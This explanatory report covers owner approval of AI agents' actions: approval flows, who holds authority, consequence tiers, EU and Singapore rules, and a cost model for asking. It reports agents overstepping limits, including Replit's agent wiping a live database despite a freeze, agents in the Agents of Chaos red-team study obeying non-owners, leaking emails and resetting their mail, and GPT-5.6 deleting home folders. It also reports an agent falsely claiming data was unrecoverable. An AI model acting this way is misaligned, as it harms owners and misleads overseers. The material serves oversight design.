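# Human Approval of AI Agents' Actions: Who Approves, When an Approval Goes Stale, and How Agents Learn from Corrections

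## What it means for an owner to approve an agent's actions

Owner approval is a safeguard for AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that plan and take actions through other software over several steps. Before an agent does something consequential, such as sending an email or paying an invoice, its software stops and shows the pending action to a person, who allows or refuses it. That person is normally the owner, who has administrative authority over the agent and can grant, change or withdraw its permissions. The owner can also authorise someone else to decide, so whoever decides on a particular request is called the approver. An approval, or confirmation, is the approver's decision to let a described action go ahead.

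The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes agents as systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), written by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents, says that no consensus definition exists. It instead lists common features of agents, which are that they plan and act with some independence, over multiple steps, towards a goal that the user sets. It also lists their usual parts, including a language model, written instructions, a memory that holds information from earlier work and, most important for approval, tools.

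### Proposed actions and executed actions

A language model produces text, so it needs a tool to do something like send an email. A tool is ordinary software that a developer makes available to the model, such as a mail program, a database query or a payment service. A tool call is a structured request to use a tool, with the tool's name and the details filled in. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own". The model emits the request, and other code runs the operation and returns the result. The model then emits another request or finishes, and a long task repeats this loop many times.

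An agent's action starts as a proposal, which is only data, and may later be carried out. Before that happens, software can hold the proposal, show it to someone, change it or discard it. Approval has to take place in this interval, but the developer can't always step in then. Anthropic runs the code for web search and a few other tools on its own servers, and the developer's application usually sees the call only after it has finished, which is too late for an approval step inside the application.

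Telling the model not to do something is a different kind of control, because an instruction influences what the model proposes but doesn't limit what the surrounding code executes. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture on approval steps in software, illustrates this with an incident from July 2025. Replit's coding agent ran a destructive change against a live database and wiped records for about 1,200 executives and about 1,200 companies. The user had repeatedly ordered a freeze on changes, but the freeze was only in the agent's instructions. The agent still had a working password to the live database, and no person saw the exact command before it ran.

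### One email, from draft to correction

Suppose the owner of a small office chair company has an agent that answers customers, and a customer asks what 40 chairs would cost. The agent's email reply is an external action, meaning it has effects outside the agent's own workspace, and the owner has decided that such emails need approval.

1. The language model goes first. It calls a tool that reads the price list, finds $180 per chair, and drafts a reply quoting $7,200. The lookup runs without a pause, since reading a price list changes nothing. Then the model emits a second tool call, this time for the mail tool, with the customer's address and the text of the email as its details. No email has left yet.

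2. A policy check catches the call. In LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the documentation for a widely known kit for building agents, this check is a layer of code that compares each tool call with a list of tools that need review. The mail tool is on the list, so the code interrupts the agent and saves its state. The owner may be at lunch, and the task has to be able to resume later from the same point.

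3. The interface shows the owner an approval request. At its simplest this contains the name of the tool and the details of the call: who will get the email, and what it will tell them.

4. The owner decides. LangChain's kit distinguishes approving, editing and rejecting, and two of its own illustrations are emails. If the owner approves, the call runs exactly as the model proposed it. If the owner edits it, say to fix the address, the edited call runs and the model receives a note that a reviewer replaced its call, so that it does not send the original as well. If the owner rejects it, nothing runs, and the model receives an error along with any reason the owner gave. It can then draft a better email, which needs a new approval.

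5. Code checks the approval just before the email goes. UT Austin's lecture treats this as a step of its own, because time passes between a decision and its execution. Does the email still match the one the owner saw? Has the approval expired, or has the software already used it once? Is the price still $180? If any answer is wrong, the software stops and prepares a fresh request.

6. The mail tool runs and the email goes out. The software keeps a record of the approval and of what happened, and the lecture advises checking that record against the outside world instead of relying on the agent's account. (After the Replit incident the agent stated that nobody could restore the database. Somebody did.)

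7. The next day the owner notices that the quote left out the delivery charge, and tells the agent that quotes to customers outside the city must include it. This is a correction. The part at work now is the agent's memory: the software has to store the correction as a rule, with its scope and any exceptions, and supply that rule to the model the next time a quote comes up.

LangChain's kit has a fourth possible answer in step 4, "respond", which skips the tool and gives the model the owner's words in place of the tool's result. It is meant for tools that only ask the owner a question. LangChain warns developers not to use it for refusals, because the model receives the words as a successful result. If an owner used it to reply "leave this one to me", the email would not be sent, but the model might carry on as though the customer had the quote.

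### Before, during and after

Approval happens before the agent acts. Monitoring means watching the agent as it works, with some way to stop it, and review means inspecting the results afterwards. A person monitoring the chair seller's agent would have to spot the wrong price in a scrolling log and stop the agent in the moment before the email was sent, while a reviewer would see the email in the sent folder that evening.

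Reviewing an agent's action afterwards is enough when somebody can undo a mistake, but an irreversible action needs approval first. IMDA recommends human approval for irreversible actions, and its list of these includes sending communications, permanently deleting data and making payments. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the authority revised the framework on 20 May 2026, adding case studies and further practices; approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions is still central to it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls the exchange "notification rather than control" if the agent has already done something irreversible by the time it asks.

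*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a research-group leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. Scrutinizing each message would leave the leader little reason to delegate, while reviewing only overall patterns would miss things the leader cares about, such as confidentiality and courtesy in particular messages. The paper proposes that the person do most of the oversight before and after the agent acts. Beforehand, the person sets rules, limits and the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. Afterwards, the person inspects what happened and revises the rules. The proposal builds on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of a supervisor's five jobs: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. On this account, an approval request is an intervention that the person arranged in advance by setting the conditions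 for it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise starts from the premise that a person can't approve every step in a long chain. It combines approval checkpoints with monitoring and batch review, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive each action is. Few if any papers in this literature argue that a person should approve every action.

Less is documented about what people do in practice. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced software developers who use coding agents. The developers put effort into instructions and joint planning before the agent started, and they talked most about reviewing its work afterwards. They rarely watched it in real time, and most never looked at its reasoning while it ran. The researchers suspect this is because the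 developers handed over small tasks that finished quickly and were easy to check at the end. That is plausible, but the sample is small and from the summer of 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for the researchers' own employer. Mistakes in code are also easier to undo, since a developer can discard a bad change before anyone depends on it, while the chair seller cannot take back a price that has already been sent.

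### Three meanings of "human in the loop"

People often describe this as keeping a "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) distinguishes three of the phrase's histories, in aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. The person's expected role differs in each.

In aviation, the operator's role is to stay alert and prevent unintended harm. While the autopilot flies, the pilot has to understand the situation well enough to notice trouble and take over. One approach, "management by consent", deliberately requires the pilot's involvement so that the pilot stays aware of what the machine is doing. The standing worry is that the more the machine does, the less practice and awareness the operator has when it fails. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983.

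In work on autonomous weapons, a person with authority is expected to give or withhold a command. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) sets out the usual terms. With a human in the loop, the weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it can act by itself, but a person can override it. With a human out of the loop, it acts without any human input. The first two differ in practice when the person does nothing. If a request to send the quote goes unanswered, the email waits under the first arrangement and goes to the customer under the second. Owner approval is the first kind, and the rule for programmers in UT Austin's lecture is never to treat an unavailable operator as implied permission.

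In machine learning, the person's role is to teach the system. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) gives the examples of workers who label training data and email users who help improve a spam filter by marking messages as spam. The person who clicks "spam" is expected only to provide useful information, not to guard the system or authorise anything.

An agent's owner has all three jobs at once, and they can interfere with each other. Mitchell and colleagues describe how a tired owner quickly approves a doubtful plan that an attentive owner would not, if the explanation reads smoothly. If a developer then treats approvals as evidence of success when training the next version, training can favour confident, easily skimmed requests, which make careless approval even more likely. They infer this risk from known effects and did not measure it in a deployed agent, but it is still a good reason not to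 have agents learn from every approval.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) would drop the "human in the loop" metaphor for most deployed systems. In a real control loop, the paper argues, information flows to the person and instructions flow back to the machine. In many AI decision systems nothing flows back, and the phrase merely reassures people. The paper adds that loops built for learning were never designed to provide oversight. This criticism fits an approval button that people press by reflex, but it fits the approval mechanism itself less well, because a refusal returns to the agent and stops the tool call. The paper's proposed test, which applies to both, asks what effect the person has on the decision and what evidence there is for that effect.

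### How the safeguard fails

An approval step can fail in three ways, and the chair seller could run into any of them.

The owner may approve the wrong thing. Suppose the model misplaces a digit and quotes $720 for the 40 chairs. The request might show the price, but it is the thirtieth that afternoon and the owner approves it without checking. This loss of attention over a long run of requests is called approval fatigue. Or the request might contain only "Send the quote?", so even a careful owner can't see the error. In both cases, the rest of the system works correctly and sends the wrong price.

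The owner may also approve the right thing, but the software uses that approval too late or too widely. Suppose the owner approves a $7,200 quote on Friday and the mail server is down all weekend. By Monday a chair costs $195, so the correct total is $7,800, but the old email still goes out. Or suppose the owner ticks "don't ask again" with one customer in mind, and the software applies it to every customer. In both cases, the software does something the owner's approval did not cover.

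The remaining failure is a forgotten correction. The owner has explained about delivery charges, but next week's quote leaves them out again. An attentive owner will catch the omission and fix it by hand, then have to do the same the week after. A developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues saw something similar in a coding project, where the agent would make an important technical decision in one part of the work and, hours later, make a different one as if the first had never happened. That agent lost its own decision rather than a person's correction, but the chair seller's problem is much the same. A correction can only change the next quote if the model receives it when drafting that quote.

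## Who may approve

An approval protects an owner only if the person giving it has the authority to do so. The chair seller's agent exchanges messages with customers, suppliers and staff, any of whom might tell it to go ahead with something. Its software has to identify who is answering a request as well as what they answer.

### Owners, non-owners and providers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's owner, who administers it, from non-owners and the provider. Non-owners deal with the agent but have no administrative authority over it. The provider is the organisation that supplies the language model. It influences the agent's actions through training and built-in restrictions, but has no part in approving a particular email or payment.

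Non-owners can be familiar and well-meaning. The seller's customers are non-owners, and so is the seller's own bookkeeper until the seller authorises the bookkeeper to approve certain payments.

Shapira and colleagues also warn against confusing a displayed identity with verified authority. On many platforms, account holders choose the name that appears beside their chat messages. Even a genuine name doesn't show that the person may approve a given action, since the real bookkeeper may have no say over the customer database. Software has to check that the account belongs to the person it appears to belong to (authentication), and then that this person may decide on this action (authorisation).

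### Agents that obeyed the wrong people

In February 2026 the same researchers set up six agents with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to chat channels, memory and tools. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could run commands and edit files, including the files with their own instructions. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with them by email and on the chat platform Discord, and were encouraged to try to break them.

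Non-owners asked two of the agents, Mira and Doug, to run commands, transfer files and disclose their contents. The agents complied with most requests, even ones that had no clear purpose and did not benefit their owner. They refused mainly requests that looked openly suspicious. A third agent, Ash, gave a non-owner a list of 124 email records and then the text of nine emails unrelated to that person.

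The refusals were also inconsistent. When one researcher sent Doug and Mira the same request to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied, although both ran on the same model. Doug also declined to arrange a meeting with its owner for someone it found suspicious, but disclosed the owner's private email address while doing so.

An agent can ask for approval before a destructive action but ask the wrong person. In one case, a non-owner had emailed the agent Ash a secret and wanted the email deleted. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, and described resetting its whole email set-up as a "nuclear" option. The non-owner approved the reset, then approved it again when Ash double-checked. Ash wiped its local mail set-up, which the owner had to reinstall by hand, but the email stayed in the mailbox on the mail company's server.

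Shapira and colleagues had no way to measure how often such failures happen and did not try to; one counterexample is enough to show that a weakness exists. In a later web version, they add that their set-up ignored OpenClaw's security recommendations, which advise against letting several users deal with one agent or giving untrusted people direct access to its chat channels. This seriously limits what the study shows about a carefully configured agent. But a business agent that answers customers has to read messages from people its owner doesn't know, so better chat server settings would not remove the problem.

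Newer models may well refuse more of these requests, but the explanation that Shapira and colleagues offer doesn't depend on the model being weak. OpenClaw's written instructions name the owner, but the model cannot verify that a given message comes from that person. Instructions and ordinary data reach it as one stream of text. A more capable model might guess better from the text who sent a message, but it still couldn't verify the answer. In practice, they found, the agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, most recently or most forcefully.

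### Tying a decision to a person

The check therefore belongs in software outside the model. In one conversation, Ash compared the platform's fixed account identifiers and correctly refused a person posing as its owner. In another, it relied on the name and tone, mistook a non-owner for the owner, and deleted the files that held its memory and instructions. Shapira and colleagues suggest storing the owner's fixed identifier in the agent's instructions so that the check carries over between conversations. They consider this a partial remedy because it works only on platforms with stable identifiers.

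A sturdier arrangement takes the decision out of the conversation altogether. Suppose the chair seller's agent proposes to pay a $3,000 timber invoice:

1. The software puts the approval request on a separate page and notifies the seller.
2. The seller signs in, with a password and a second proof such as a code from a phone.
3. The software looks up the account in a list of people who may approve payments of that size.
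4. It stores the decision with the account, the request and the time.
5. The code that makes the payment reads this record, and pays only if the record holds a valid approval.

If somebody writes "the boss said yes" in the chat, the model may treat this as approval and propose the payment again. The record still contains no approval, so the payment isn't made.

The agent also needs its own identity. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes three ways an organisation can lose track of who authorised an action. Several people or agents may share one account; an agent may serve several people without recording whose task it is doing; or the organisation's records may fail to link the agent to anyone accountable. The report recommends giving each agent a lasting identifier, linked to a named owner,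 and a separate set of permissions. It advises against lending the agent its owner's login. If the chair seller did that, the bank's log would show the seller paying the invoice even if the seller had never seen it.

Someone else can also gain control of an owner's account, and agents need a way to detect this. In another case from *Agents of Chaos*, two agents received a claim that their owner had lost control of a Discord account. They sent a question to that same account and took the reply that all was well as proof. The claim was false, so they reached the right answer, but an intruder would have sent the same reply. The agents also rejected every other form of proof offered, so an owner who really had lost the account could not have proved their identity to them. Owners need to choose a second channel for confirming their identity before anything goes wrong.

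### Authority in a team

When an agent has a single owner, the person who wants something done is usually also the person who may approve it. In a team, these can be different people. Suppose the chair company has grown, and a sales assistant asks the agent to delete discontinued models from the stock database, which the warehouse manager is responsible for. The sales assistant can say what the sales team wants but can't approve the deletion on the manager's behalf, so the agent has to send the request to the manager.

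Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about a feature of its coding agent, describes an incident from the company's log. A user told the agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a shared group of computers. The agent looked through the tasks, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. The user had authority over their own job, but this one might have belonged to someone else. Anthropic's default rules now block changes to shared resources and to jobs that the agent did not create. As a less blunt alternative, a team could keep a register of who is responsible for each database, account or folder, and send each request to that person.

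A team may want two approvers for a few destructive actions. Neither should be the requester, and each has to check the action independently. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, an organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The rule doesn't apply to police, migration, border and asylum uses where it is considered disproportionate under the law.

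The two approvers need to check the evidence separately. The two agents that checked their owner's account treated their agreement as reassurance, though both relied on the same doubtful evidence. Two managers who each read the agent's summary but never open the stock database would have much the same problem. Using two approvers also takes twice as much attention, so it makes sense only for a short list of actions.

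Sharing an agent also raises a confidentiality problem. An approval request about somebody's salary should go to the payroll manager, not the whole sales channel. Reid and colleagues point out that developers train most models for conversations with one user, and that these models are poor at tracking who may see what. They cite a test in which models leaked private information in roughly 40% of tasks that involved summarising meetings between several parties, despite explicit privacy instructions. They recommend giving the agent a separate working context for each person it serves, and only the data it may pass on.

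### When the owner is away

Some requests will arrive while the approver is asleep or on a plane. The software can keep the action waiting, pass the request to a deputy, or refuse it after a time limit.

Anthropic's coding agent has a strict version of the last option. In its "auto mode", a program reviews actions in place of the user. If the program blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the software stops the model and turns to the user. If the agent is running without an interface, for example inside an automated script, there is no user to turn to, so the software ends the process.

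Refusing by default is the right starting point for an email or a payment, since the owner can usually still send it the next morning. But if the chair seller's agent has already cancelled a delivery and needs approval to book its replacement, a refusal leaves the customer with no delivery. The software should either ask before cancelling or alert a person if the replacement is refused.

A deputy avoids the delay, but only if the owner has appointed one beforehand. The owner should make the appointment in the same administrative settings as the agent's other permissions, with an end date and a limit on what the deputy may approve. The agent must not appoint a deputy itself, as Ash effectively did when it accepted a non-owner's approval to reset its mail. In a separate episode, Ash spent more than an hour giving in to a researcher who demanded that it leave the Discord server. Nobody with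 authority over Ash intervened until the owner told it that it could remove anyone who wanted it gone. Ash then agreed at once to stay.

An approver with 200 requests waiting is not much more available than one who is away. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum review load for each person and monitoring how long requests have been waiting. When the load exceeds the limit, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

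An owner may also leave the organisation for good while the agent they authorised keeps its access. The organisation needs a rule that, on the owner's last day, either the agent's permissions expire or a named successor takes them over and authorises the agent again.

### Agents that direct other agents

In many systems, a lead agent, or orchestrator, now divides a large task among subagents. This makes authority harder to trace, because a subagent gets its instructions from another agent rather than from a person.

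Suppose the chair seller tells the orchestrator to "tidy up the customer list". The orchestrator decides that this means removing inactive customers, and tells a subagent to delete everyone without an order since 2024, although the seller never mentioned deletion. Anthropic explains that the orchestrator's instruction arrives where a user's message would normally be, so the subagent sees a clear, specific order that looks fully authorised.

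Anthropic therefore checks the handoff itself, while the software can still recognise the instruction as an agent's choice, and can stop the delegation there. A second check reviews the subagent's actions when it returns its results, since something it read while working may have misdirected it. This check only attaches a warning for the orchestrator, and by then the subagent may already have acted.

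Reid and colleagues discuss a related failure, known in computer security as the "confused deputy". (The deputy here is software, not an absent owner's stand-in.) An agent that lacks permission for an action asks another agent that has it, and the second agent carries out the action. Ordinary software can make the same mistake, but agents built on language models are especially prone to it because developers generally don't train the models to question the authority behind an instruction.

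They recommend narrowing permissions at every handoff. If the orchestrator may change any customer record, the subagent that corrects postal addresses should have access only to addresses. They also recommend a new authorisation check before each privileged action, particularly after a handoff, a delay or a retry. An instruction from further up the chain then counts as a request, not as evidence that someone approved it. In the customer list example, the seller would therefore receive an approval request that names the deletion, even if the orchestrator had already ordered it.

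Withdrawals of authority must also pass down the chain. If the seller revokes a permission mid-task, the change must interrupt agents already running. Subagents can keep working even after somebody shuts down the orchestrator, so Reid and colleagues advise passing the shutdown signal to every subagent and limiting each one's lifespan in case the signal fails.

### What law and official guidance require

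Of the four main official texts on this subject, two are binding law in the European Union, and whether they apply depends on what an agent does. The other two address agents directly but are not binding.

| Text | Binding? | Does it reach an ordinary office or coding agent? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | Only if the agent's job is a high-risk use |
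| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Yes, already | Only if the agent makes significant decisions about people |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | No | Yes, as advice to organisations that deploy agents |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative of NIST, the US standards institute | No | Potentially, through the standards that come out of it |

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, override their output and stop them. Overseers must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These requirements don't oblige a person to approve each action in advance.

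Article 26 addresses who may approve more directly. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior employee who is not allowed to refuse approval would not meet that description. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, criticises companies for pointing to an organisational chart and assuming that this is enough.

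Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, has postponed them. Systems for listed uses such as recruitment and credit assessment have until 2 December 2027. AI in products covered by EU product-safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts, has until 2 August 2028. A system on the market before its date generally comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. A hiring agent that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside these rules for some time.

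The Act has no separate category for agents, as Steptoe's *AI Agents Navigating Emerging Risks and Compliance Challenges Under EU Law* notes, so whether an agent is high-risk depends on its job. The high-risk uses on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include sorting CVs, scoring exams and scoring credit, but not ordinary programming or quoting prices for chairs. An agent's classification can change when its job does. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that summarises internal documents, which may carry few duties until someone connects it to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants.

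*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that the GDPR applies alongside the AI Act. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

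An approval step takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the human involvement is meaningful. European data protection authorities said in guidelines revised in 2018 that a token gesture is not enough. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. If the chair seller's agent recommended whether to give individual customers credit, and an employee approved every recommendation unread, the company would have a hard time arguing that a person had decided.

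The framework from Singapore's IMDA recommends human approval for irreversible actions. It also advises organisations to extend identity management to agents, so that they can track what each agent does and establish who is accountable for it. This advice suits quoting and coding agents as well as hiring systems, but it is not legally binding.

NIST announced its initiative in February 2026, with agent identity, authorisation and security among its priorities. Its cybersecurity centre argues that organisations must understand how identification, authentication and authorisation apply to agents to realise their benefits. The initiative could eventually matter a good deal to ordinary office software, because a common standard would let a bank or mail service check for itself which agent is acting, for whom, and with what permission.

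## Which actions need approval, and at what point in a task

After settling who may approve actions, an owner has to decide which actions are worth interrupting that person for. The chair seller's agent might make several hundred tool calls in a day, and most of them only look something up. Developers usually sort actions by how much damage a mistake could do and how easily somebody could undo it.

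### Five tiers of consequence

In the UT Austin lecture, the computer scientist Emmett Witchel sorts actions into five tiers and gives each a default control. The chair company's examples are added here for comparison.

| Tier | Witchel's examples | At the chair company | Default control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Reading code, inspecting logs | Looking up a price | Automatic, with narrow access rights |
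| Local and reversible | Editing a private working copy, running tests | Drafting a quote | Automatic, with a record of changes and a clean-up |
| Shared and reversible | Proposing a draft code change to a team | Putting a draft quote in the shared folder | Notify people |
| External and consequential | Sending an email, publishing a grade, releasing software | Emailing the quote | A person approves the exact action |
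| Irreversible or destructive | Deleting data, replacing a master security key | Deleting the customer database | Two people, or an emergency procedure |

The emergency "break-glass" procedure requires stronger proof of identity and fuller logging, and someone reviews its use afterwards. An action's tier depends on its impact, not on how hard it is to carry out. Deleting the customer database may take one short command, while changing the layout of the price list could take the agent an hour and do no harm.

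The same tool can do harmless and harmful things, so it doesn't belong to a single tier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the example of sending code to an online repository, which is routine if the repository is the team's private one but a leak if it is public. Anthropic's automated reviewer therefore checks the destination before it allows the action. A list of tool names can't make this distinction, so the software has to look at the details of each call.

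*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, uses coarser tiers. The agent can read without approval, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and payments, deletions and external messages need something stricter. AWS also considers circumstances such as the time of day, how often the agent has made similar requests and whether anything unusual has happened recently. A $300 payment might then need approval at 3 a.m. but not at noon. AWS wants fixed rules to determine the final tier, because a language model that reads the same untrusted material as the agent could be misled into rating a dangerous action as safe.

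The bottom tier is less safe than it looks, because nobody can undo a disclosure. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and 107 answered questions about permissions. Of these, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. But 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, while only 23.4% would never let it delete anything, which makes sense if they have backups. The researchers recruited partly through their own contacts and social media, so the exact percentages matter less than the ordering. The chair seller can best protect the payroll file by keeping it out of the agent's reach, so that nobody has to decide whether to approve access.

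### From Operator's three levels to a written policy

OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, was an agent that used a web browser by looking at screenshots and clicking. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes three levels of control, based on the severity of a possible mistake and how easily the user could reverse it:

- **Confirmation.** Operator asked before it completed a purchase, sent an email or deleted a calendar event.
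- **Watch mode.** On sensitive sites such as email, Operator paused whenever the user became inactive or left the page.
- **Refusal.** Operator declined some tasks altogether, including banking transactions and share trading.

OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* also describes a takeover mode in which users typed passwords and payment details themselves and Operator took no screenshots.

Before adding these safeguards, OpenAI ran the model on 100 typical tasks and found 13 troublesome errors. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. On 607 test tasks with the safeguards in place, the model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. That looks optimistic, because if the model asks 92% of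 the time, users would have to catch about 98% of the mistakes in those requests for the risk to fall that far.

ChatGPT agent, Operator's direct successor, kept all three levels. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the model asked for approval before 91% of relevant actions, and before almost all payments, high-stakes messages and changes to access permissions.

By July 2026 OpenAI had moved to written policies. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the model follows a general policy for high-risk actions and a second confirmation policy that developers can adapt for their applications. The chair seller's developer, for example, could write that the agent must ask before quoting more than $5,000. OpenAI can also change its own policy quickly when it finds a problem. Sol, the largest model in the family, scored 0.98 on confirming payments, 0.99 on high-stakes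 messages and 0.93 on other confirmations. If these scores measure the same thing as the earlier ones, Sol still skips about one in 14 of those other confirmations.

A check in code, like the one in LangChain's kit, would catch every call on its list, but it works best when each tool has a recognisable purpose. A browser agent mostly clicks, and a click that buys 40 chairs can be hard to distinguish in code from one that opens a menu. The model's judgement may then be the only practical way to tell them apart. If the agent has a separate payment tool, the developer has no such reason to rely on the model's judgement.

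### Confirming an action or taking it over

Developers also have to choose what the approver can do with a request. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* compares two options, using an agent that books time off for employees.

With "user confirmation", the employee sees the proposed booking and answers yes or no. If the answer is yes, the agent makes the booking. With "return of control", the agent prepares the booking and hands it back to the application, which shows the employee a form with the start date and number of days filled in. An employee who notices that the leave starts on a Sunday can correct the date, and the application then makes the booking itself.

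The second option suits actions that the agent gets nearly right, since the employee doesn't have to refuse and explain. But the employee's edits can invalidate the agent's checks. Suppose an employee with five days of leave asks for three. The agent checks the balance and returns the form, and the employee changes the three to 100. The booking system then has to check the balance again. AWS notes that return of control takes more work to build, and that developers switch it on for a whole group of actions, whereas they can require confirmation for a single one. A yes or no is enough for deleting a database, but the form is probably worth the extra work for a quote with a price, an address and a delivery date.

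### When asking pays

Tiers are a rough substitute for a calculation. Suppose the agent is about to act, and let

- *p* be the chance that the action is harmful,
- *L* be the loss if a harmful action goes through,
- *d* be the catch rate, the share of harmful actions that the approver blocks, and
- *c* be the cost of asking once, including the approver's time and any delay.

If the software doesn't ask, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it asks, the approver still misses a share 1 − *d* of the harmful actions, so the expected cost is *p* × *L* × (1 − *d*) + *c*. Asking is cheaper when

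*p* × *L* > *p* × *L* × (1 − *d*) + *c*,

which simplifies to

***p* × *L* × *d* > *c*.**

The left side is the loss that asking prevents on average, and the right side is the price of asking.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chair seller's agent is about to pay a supplier. One such payment in 1,000 is harmful (*p* = 0.001), a harmful payment loses $20,000, and asking for approval costs $2, or two minutes of somebody's time at $60 an hour. The expected loss without asking is $20, so asking is worthwhile only if 20 × *d* is more than 2, where *d* is the share of harmful payments the approver catches. An approver who catches half of them saves an average of $10 for every $2 spent, but the company would do better not to ask one who catches only one in twenty, since that saves $1 for every $2. An approver could plausibly fall below the threshold of 0.1, given that testers in Anthropic's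 experiment caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

Actions that are harder to reverse have a larger *L* in the rule. If the agent gets one draft quote in 20 wrong and a wrong draft costs $1 to fix, the expected loss is five cents per draft, too little to justify asking. Deleting files can cause a much larger loss. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that the model wiped users' entire home folders in "a handful" of cases while running with full access and no protective barrier. OpenAI called this extremely rare. When *L* is that large, asking can be justified even if *p* is tiny.

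Better models lower *p*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to lose data or make unauthorised transactions. If a better model cut *p* in the payment example to 0.0001, the expected loss would be $2, and even a perfect approver would only break even. On this reasoning, owners should require approval for fewer actions as agents improve, unless they also trust the agents with larger sums. They probably will.

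### What the rule leaves out

Nobody knows *p* exactly, and even after 1,000 harmless payments in a row, it could plausibly be as high as 0.003. Suppose the seller thinks *p* is equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.01. The average is about 0.005, which makes the expected loss about $101 and lowers the required catch rate to 2%. The higher guess accounts for almost all of that average, so an owner who is this unsure should lean towards asking. Software can revise its estimate as the agent builds up a record, or learn when to ask from the owner's past decisions, but a short record contains little evidence about rare disasters.

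Some losses can't sensibly be given a dollar value. Any figure for Operator's misdated medication reminder would be arbitrary, and the patient who bears that loss may not be the person who saves two minutes by not checking. The same is true of a leaked salary or a customer's private address. It is better to leave such actions out of the calculation and set a fixed rule that the agent must always ask first or must never take them.

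The approver can also refuse a good action. Suppose the seller wrongly refuses one good payment in 200, and each wrong refusal costs $300 in late fees and lost goodwill. That adds about $1.50 to the cost of asking, and the required catch rate rises from 10% to about 17.5%.

The rule's most serious omission is the effect of requests on one another. Because of approval fatigue, *d* depends on how often the software asks for approval. AWS warns that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the seller gets ten important requests a day, each with an expected loss of $20, and catches half of the harmful ones. That prevents $100 of losses a day on average. If 90 trivial requests then push the catch rate down to 20%, the seller prevents only $40. The trivial requests have cost $60 a day, not counting the time spent on them.

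Finally, the rule compares asking with doing nothing, and other options are often better. The software could save the quote as a draft, which moves it from the fourth tier to the third, or hold an outgoing email for ten minutes so that the seller can recall it. Both reduce *L*. An automated reviewer could check every action at a much lower *c*, and a person would then look only at the few it flags.

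### Plan, action or finished result

An approver can step in before the work starts, before each action, or when the result is ready. Suppose the chair seller tells the agent to raise prices by 5% and inform 60 regular customers.

The agent can first show a plan to update the price list and then email the customers. Reading it takes a minute, and the seller may remember that two customers have fixed-price contracts. Changing the plan at this point takes almost no work. But the plan doesn't contain the 60 emails, because the agent hasn't written them yet. Witchel gives the example of an agent told to "fix grades and notify everyone", which finds out whose grades to change and whom to notify only while doing the work. Approving the goal can't count as approving those details, because nobody has seen them.

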